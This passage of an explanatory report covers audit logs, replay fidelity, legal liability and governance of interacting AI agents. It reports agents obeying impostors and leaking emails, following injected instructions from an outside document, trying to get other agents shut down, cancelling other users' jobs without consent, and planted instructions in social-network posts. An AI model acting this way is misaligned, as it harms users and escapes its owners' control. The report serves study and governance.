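| Every tool call, with its arguments and result | What the agents did, whatever they later wrote about it |
| Everything each agent read before acting | Whether it ignored a fact or never received it |
| The origin of each message and the messages it relies on | Which agent introduced a false statement |
| The chain of delegation and permissions | Who asked for the action, and with what authority |
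| Blocked attempts, retries and human approvals | Whether an agent worked around a refusal |
| Versions of models, prompts and tools, with saved data and random state | Whether anyone can repeat the run |

The surrounding software should write all of these records, as it already writes the bank's log of tool calls. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an incomplete log can be misleading. Suppose one agent delegates a task to another, which uses an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, that agent looks responsible for a request it didn't originate. *SARC* (2026) therefore proposes that every entry record who requested, planned and executed the action, with which tool and under whose authority.

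A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the bank requires a compliance officer to approve certain accounts but doesn't record approvals, the other entries can't show whether anyone broke the rule. The record also has to resist later changes, especially if the people who keep it may be at fault. One method stores a short mathematical fingerprint of each entry in the next, so that an altered entry no longer matches its fingerprint. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

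Audita goes further by having each agent sign its messages and cite the ones it acted on. Under its assumptions, forged entries cannot make a rule-following agent look at fault. One assumption is that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. If the bank's agents share a customer record that the log doesn't cover, the audit could clear the agent that planted a false note in that record.

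### Why a replay may differ from the original

Even a complete copy of the data may not be enough to repeat a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and compared what happened next with the original run. At a tool failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 replays differed from the original, and at 20%, 20 of them did. The saved states left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. When they restored that too, all 24 replays matched the original.

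Before that fix, restored copies of the same state always matched each other, although many differed from the original. A bank that tested its replay by comparing two copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay worked. The differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, but a fixed program chose every action, and a language model might react to a tool failure quite differently.

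Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the same printed output, database changes and test result. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were only in messages about expired logins. When only the database changes and test results were compared, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets. This would satisfy an investigator who wants to know how a run ended. It would be less useful to one who wants to let a live agent continue, because the agent would read the changed messages.

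The language model also adds randomness. Shah points out that a model running on a provider's servers can give different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the calculation depends slightly on which other requests the server is processing. The bank can replay a run exactly if the model is on its own computer and handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Du and Chen also require the same model weights. If the provider has updated the model since the failure, a rerun tests whether the new model would make the mistake. That is useful before the bank reopens the service, but it may not explain what happened. With a hosted model, the bank can usually only estimate how likely it is that a different step would have changed the outcome.

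### Who answers for it in law?

Legal responsibility for a failure in the bank's pipeline is easier to assign than technical fault, because one company chose and connected all the agents. California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's AI Act divides duties between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them, and requires high-risk systems to record events so that others can trace them.

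In a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that such rules assume a simple chain of command, in which a developer builds a system, a company deploys it and a user directs it. An orchestrator may instead choose other companies' agents while it works, so that no person selected the combination. Srinivasan sees three legal difficulties:

- Product liability treats components as fixed parts that a manufacturer chose, but here software chose them during the task.
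- Employers and other principals answer for what they authorised, but the chain of authority may break when one company's agent passes work to another's.
- Courts can divide fault among several wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each contributed, which most systems don't record.

AB 316 rules out one defense but doesn't decide which of several companies should pay. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that an orchestrator has authority over its subagents but sees little of their reasoning, while a subagent controls its own action but lacks the context. Blame may then fall on a human operator, such as the bank's compliance officer, who could not have prevented the failure.

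Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer of each agent, and a standard way to verify an agent's identity. Parts of this already exist. The US standards institute NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and the OpenTelemetry project has published a common format for logging agents' actions. Singapore released a governance framework for agents in January. But according to Srinivasan, no law requires anyone to use such tools across companies.

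*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests limiting the problem by contract. At set points in a chain of delegation, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept the liability, and it would need to know what risks it was taking on.

Better records would help courts, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the loss. Suppose the bank had bought its intake and research agents from two suppliers, and their errors in the register case cost a fraud victim £90,000. If a court divided the loss by fault, it might charge each supplier £45,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the full amount from either supplier, and the two would settle the shares between themselves. Srinivasan's other option is to presume that the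 orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise, which would give that developer a strong reason to keep good logs.

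## What changes when the parts have different owners?

Until now the bank has owned every agent in its pipeline, so it could read their logs, narrow their permissions and switch them off. Suppose Harlow Trading now sends its own agent to apply for the account. The bank can draw that agent on its diagram, but it cannot read the agent's instructions, test it or shut it down. Locating a risk requires someone who can both see the part in question and change it, and there may be no such person in this case.

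### Three tiers of control

A 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sorts systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept shared rules, which they negotiate or take from a platform such as an online marketplace. The third is an open environment, where agents deal with unknown parties and no authority binds them all.

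| | One organisation | Several under shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | It reads every agent's log | Each owner reads its own logs, and the platform sees what members agree to share | Each owner reads only its own logs |
| Authorise | It sets every permission | Each owner authorises its own agents, within the shared rules | Each owner authorises its own agents, and nobody can make strangers prove whom they act for |
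| Test | It tests the whole system | Members test the whole together, or each tests against imitations of the others | Each owner tests against imagined opponents |
| Stop | It shuts everything down | Each owner stops its own agents, and the platform can suspend agents or pause all activity | Each owner stops only its own agents |

An organisation enters a tier by deciding where to deploy its agents, but its customers can move it into another. The bank built its intake agent to talk to people. If a customer lets an AI browser answer the questions, the system now includes an agent that the bank doesn't govern, and nothing forces that agent to disclose that it is an AI. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly place such systems in the first tier. They also count a department or team as an organisation if it has its own authority.

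Two controls that worked within the bank, one of them the fixed form, become weaker when the agents have different owners. Harlow's agent might fill in the "verified owner" box because the company's accountant confirmed the name, while the bank's intake agent takes "verified" to mean that somebody checked a passport. The two sides then disagree about what the form means even though it is complete. Shared definitions and joint tests would help, but the bank can't impose either on its own.

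Mistakes are also harder to undo when the parts have different owners. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then realises partway through a negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the seller were another department of the same company, a manager could cancel the order. With an outside seller, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the agent commits would prevent the overspend, and a cooling-off period would give the buyer time to withdraw.

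### One agent for everyone, or one each

Separate ownership can cause harm even when no agent is hostile. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has an agent of their own. Unlike the teams of coders in the sepsis project, these agents had no common goal. The 77 scenarios fall into four environments, and in each one the users compete for something they share:

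- researchers share an overnight computing budget;
- programmers share a queue for merging code before a deadline;
- patients share a clinic's full calendar;
- friends or colleagues share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip booking.

In one budget scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model produces, but their 92 jobs would need 288 million. Each researcher tells their agent about their own deadlines and what happens if a job isn't finished. The agents can start, shrink or cancel jobs, including other people's. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the value the best possible plan would achieve.

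The table gives the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could send each other messages. The clinic score counts a case as a success only if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the patient who gave up the slot gets a new one.

| Environment | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
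| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

In the fourth environment, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Under the shared budget, many agents in larger teams never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so judging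 the system only by its total output would favor the runs in which agents interfered with other users' work.

### When talking doesn't help

Communication helped much more with the budget than at the clinic. Budget teams that couldn't send messages reached only 7% and 2% of the best outcome. At the clinic, teams using four of the five models tested did as well or better without messages. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them. Clinic agents that couldn't send messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, which contained much of the same information.

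Missing information also wasn't the usual reason Opus 5 teams failed patients whose facts came in over several calls. In 80% of these failures, some agent had every fact about the patient's urgency by the end. In 57%, the agent that last acted on the case had all of these facts and still didn't secure the appointment. Opus 5 agents tended to book the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

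In the group orders, special requests were usually sent but often arrived too late. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but the request was in the text it was working from in only 47% to 67%. When the request was missing from that text, the final order met it 19% to 36% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% when it was there. An investigator relying on a log of sent messages would have wrongly concluded that the agent had ignored its instructions.

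### Repairs, and who could make them

Paliskara and colleagues found a fix that worked in each environment. At the clinic, they told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on facts from other callers, such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators had scored 84.3% and 74.2%, but they were using their original instructions. The result therefore shows that separate agents can do this job well, but it doesn't show that they would beat a coordinator with equally good instructions.

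For the shared budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead did better than teams without one at every team size, whether the lead had sole control over the jobs or could only give advice. In the merge queue, a lead was unnecessary, because Opus 5 agents did about as well without one once they all knew the release manager's order of priorities.

The repair for group orders was a small check in ordinary software that blocked the order until the agent placing it had read all its messages. When the researchers reran failed cases with this check, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs honoured the request. Part of that improvement came from rerunning alone, since 45.5% honoured it when the cases were rerun unchanged. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% with the check and 30.3% without it. Letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than rerunning the cases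 unchanged.

The unread-message check fixes a failure at the interface where it occurs, as someone who favours dividing systems would hope. But only the platform that takes the order can install it. The clinic can't rewrite the instructions of its patients' agents, although it could publish its booking rules and refuse requests that break them. Appointing a lead agent requires either every owner's consent or a platform that imposes one. Paliskara and colleagues controlled the whole experiment, so they could make any of these changes at once. They warn that a lead may not be available in systems that arise without a plan.

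### Agents that strangers can reach

An owner also has to worry about people who have no authority over an agent but can send it messages. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email, chat accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. The agents ran on two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Twenty AI researchers tried for two weeks to make them misbehave. The study shows that certain failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

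The agents did most of what strangers asked unless a request looked obviously harmful. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal an identity number but passed on the full email that contained it.

Whether an agent recognized an impostor depended on the channel they used. When a researcher posed as the agent's owner in a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher's account, the agent noticed the deception. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the researcher as its owner. The researcher could then get the agent to delete its own memory and give administrative control to someone else.

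Problems also spread from one agent to others. A non-owner persuaded an agent to adopt a document as its rules, kept edit access to it, and later added new instructions. The agent removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with a second agent, unprompted. The instructions arrived through a file on an outside website, another channel that a diagram of messages would not show.

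In another test, a non-owner told two agents to answer each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and began designing a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. One of them also started a background task with no end date. The bill went to the agents' side, not to the non-owner.

Some agents protected each other. For example, Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests of both agents, and Mira decided to stop complying. But the two had the same owner, so this is weak evidence about agents that belong to different people. Agreement between the two could also mislead them. When someone claimed by email that their owner's chat account had been stolen, both agents checked by asking that same account, and each treated the other's agreement as further confirmation.

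Even an agent with one owner depends on an outside company if it runs on that company's model. Shapira and colleagues asked an agent running on Kimi K2.5 about a Hong Kong court case and about research on censorship in language models. The provider's service repeatedly cut off the answers with an unexplained error. The agent's owner could see the error but couldn't find its cause or remove it.

### Incidents on open networks

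Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. One of their own agents disabled its email program while trying to delete a secret, then posted about it on Moltbook. An agent from outside the laboratory put their agent on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The accusation was wrong, and nobody had given the accuser the job of policing other agents.

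Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in Moltbook posts for other agents to follow. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Another investigation found that anyone could alter existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after an owner had checked it. It also traced about 1.5 million agents to around 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person, so an agent that trusts a claim because many others repeat it may be relying on a single person.

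Harm can also cross an ownership boundary when all the agents come from one company. Paliskara and colleagues name two incidents in which groups of agents caused serious harm. One involved Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the other involved the German wikis that OpenAI's test agents edited. The people who ran the wikis had no part in designing those tests.

### Proposals for open networks

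One answer is to give an agent so little power that it doesn't matter whom it meets. Reid and colleagues recommend narrow goals, few tools and tests against hostile opponents for agents such as customer-service assistants. This would suit the bank's intake agent, which can't open accounts anyway, but not agents that have to negotiate or buy things. Most proposals for those agents start with identity.

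An identity system would give each agent a digital credential that links it to a responsible person or company. Harlow's agent could then prove that it acts for Harlow, and a reputation service could detect that ninety favourable reviews all came from one owner. The technical standards are mature, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted organisation that issues credentials to agents. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because no central office knows everyone who might rely on it. Short expiry dates limit the damage, but agents that work for months would need constant renewals.

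An agent's identity shows whom it represents but not what it may do. An owner can control this by delegating authority for a specific task, narrowing that authority each time one agent passes work to another, and having it checked again before every important action. Part of this is already in commercial use. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to make purchases through Mastercard's Agent Pay, and the shop and the banks can tell that an agent made the payment.

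Shared records would let investigators follow a failure from one company to the next. Each company would sign a tamper-evident log of its own agents' actions. A company's signature proves that it stands by its account, but the account could still be false. If Harlow's log and the bank's log disagree about what Harlow's agent submitted, someone still has to decide which log to believe.

Tomašev and colleagues (2025), whose work Reid and colleagues summarise, look beyond individual agents to markets and institutions. They propose detecting dangerous abilities that agents have only in combination by mapping which agents influence which others and looking for places where ability is concentrating. They also describe a feedback loop in which capable agents earn more money, buy more computing power and become more capable.

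Reid and colleagues draw market designs from this and related work, including prices, quotas or rationing for shared resources, and automatic pauses when total use passes a limit. A simple quota would divide 100 million tokens equally among four researchers, giving each 25 million. No agent could then take everything, but some tokens would go to unimportant jobs while urgent ones waited. A price would let researchers with urgent jobs pay for more, but it would favour whoever had the most money, which could strengthen the feedback loop. So someone would have to decide what the market is for before choosing its rules.

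| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Mature technical standards | An issuer that most people trust |
| Delegated authority | Card payments by agents | A reliable way to tell everyone that an owner has withdrawn it |
| Shared records | Methods for signing logs and detecting changes | Any means of making strangers keep them |
| Reputation scores | Early registries of agents | A score that resists fake identities and inflated praise |
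| Emergency pauses | Pauses in financial markets | A pause that works across platforms |
| Monitoring whole populations | Early research methods | An operator with a view of most agents |
| New market institutions | Written designs | Any use at scale |

Most of the items in the table are missing organisations rather than missing inventions. A single company can adopt an identity standard right away, but it gains little until the agents it deals with use the same one.

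### Does a duty attach to the model, the agent or the system?

Official bodies have begun to address interacting agents, mainly through advice. Reid and colleagues report that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, found that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents add further risks. NIST's standards initiative, announced in February, prioritises the identity, authorisation and security of agents. Reid and colleagues recommend Singapore's framework and guidance from Australia's signals agency and its Five Eyes intelligence partners as sources on governing single agents. Their own report covers interactions between agents more fully, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to any action.

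A duty placed on a model's developer covers what training can change. For example, Reid and colleagues worry that training for greater ability may make agents' reasoning unreadable to the people supervising them, and only developers can prevent that. But a developer doesn't choose which agents will interact or what they will share.

A duty can instead fall on whoever runs an agent. Reid and colleagues think an identifiable party should be accountable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. This works well for the agent that overspent its limit but badly for the shared computing budget, where more than two-thirds of the achievable value was lost even though most agents did nothing that anyone would call a violation.

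For failures of that kind, Reid and colleagues argue that governance has to target the whole system of interacting agents. The bank can take responsibility for its own pipeline, and a marketplace could do the same for the agents it admits. In an open environment, no one has the authority to do this. Even a company that saw a failure spreading and could stop part of it might hesitate, because it is unclear what legal protection it would have if it interrupted other companies' business.

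The people at risk are often not the ones who could reduce the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. The survey covered AI as a whole, so its results don't show how to divide duties among the owners of interacting agents.

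### Would one coordinator be safer?

If separate agents do so much worse, people could let one agent serve everyone. The results of Paliskara and colleagues make this a serious option. The coordinator did not need to negotiate, never missed a message from another agent, and almost always merged code in order of its value.

However, much of its advantage seems to come from having a clear order of priorities, which separate agents can also have. Advisory leads improved the budget teams without taking control of anyone's jobs, and a published order was enough for Opus 5 in the merge queue. An owner who keeps a separate agent can also replace it or withdraw.

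A coordinator also has to read everyone's requests. Reid and colleagues cite an older test in which models summarising meetings revealed private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. Today's models may do better, but a leak from a coordinator can expose every user at once. Its mistakes can also affect every user at once, as the experiments with errors planted in a hub showed.

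A single coordinating agent may not serve all its users equally. A score based on total value can be high even if one researcher gets nothing, so whoever defines value decides who loses. When two users have opposed interests, such as a buyer and a seller, one agent can't bargain hard for both. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe AI risks. They put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm within five years above 10%, even with practical safeguards. They were considering society as a whole rather than a booking system, but the concern becomes relevant as more organisations depend on one coordinator. Competition between developers and between states was also among their top five risks, so keeping everything separate doesn't guarantee safety either.

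How dangerous a coordinator is depends on what it controls and whether its users can leave. A clinic already decides who gets an urgent appointment, so giving that decision to one agent shifts little power, and the clinic can be held accountable for it. A coordinator that every bank, customer and supplier had to use would be far more dangerous, even if it made fewer mistakes. For most shared resources, it is probably safer to let owners keep their own agents and give a common body control over one narrow thing, such as the budget, the calendar or the final approval of an order.
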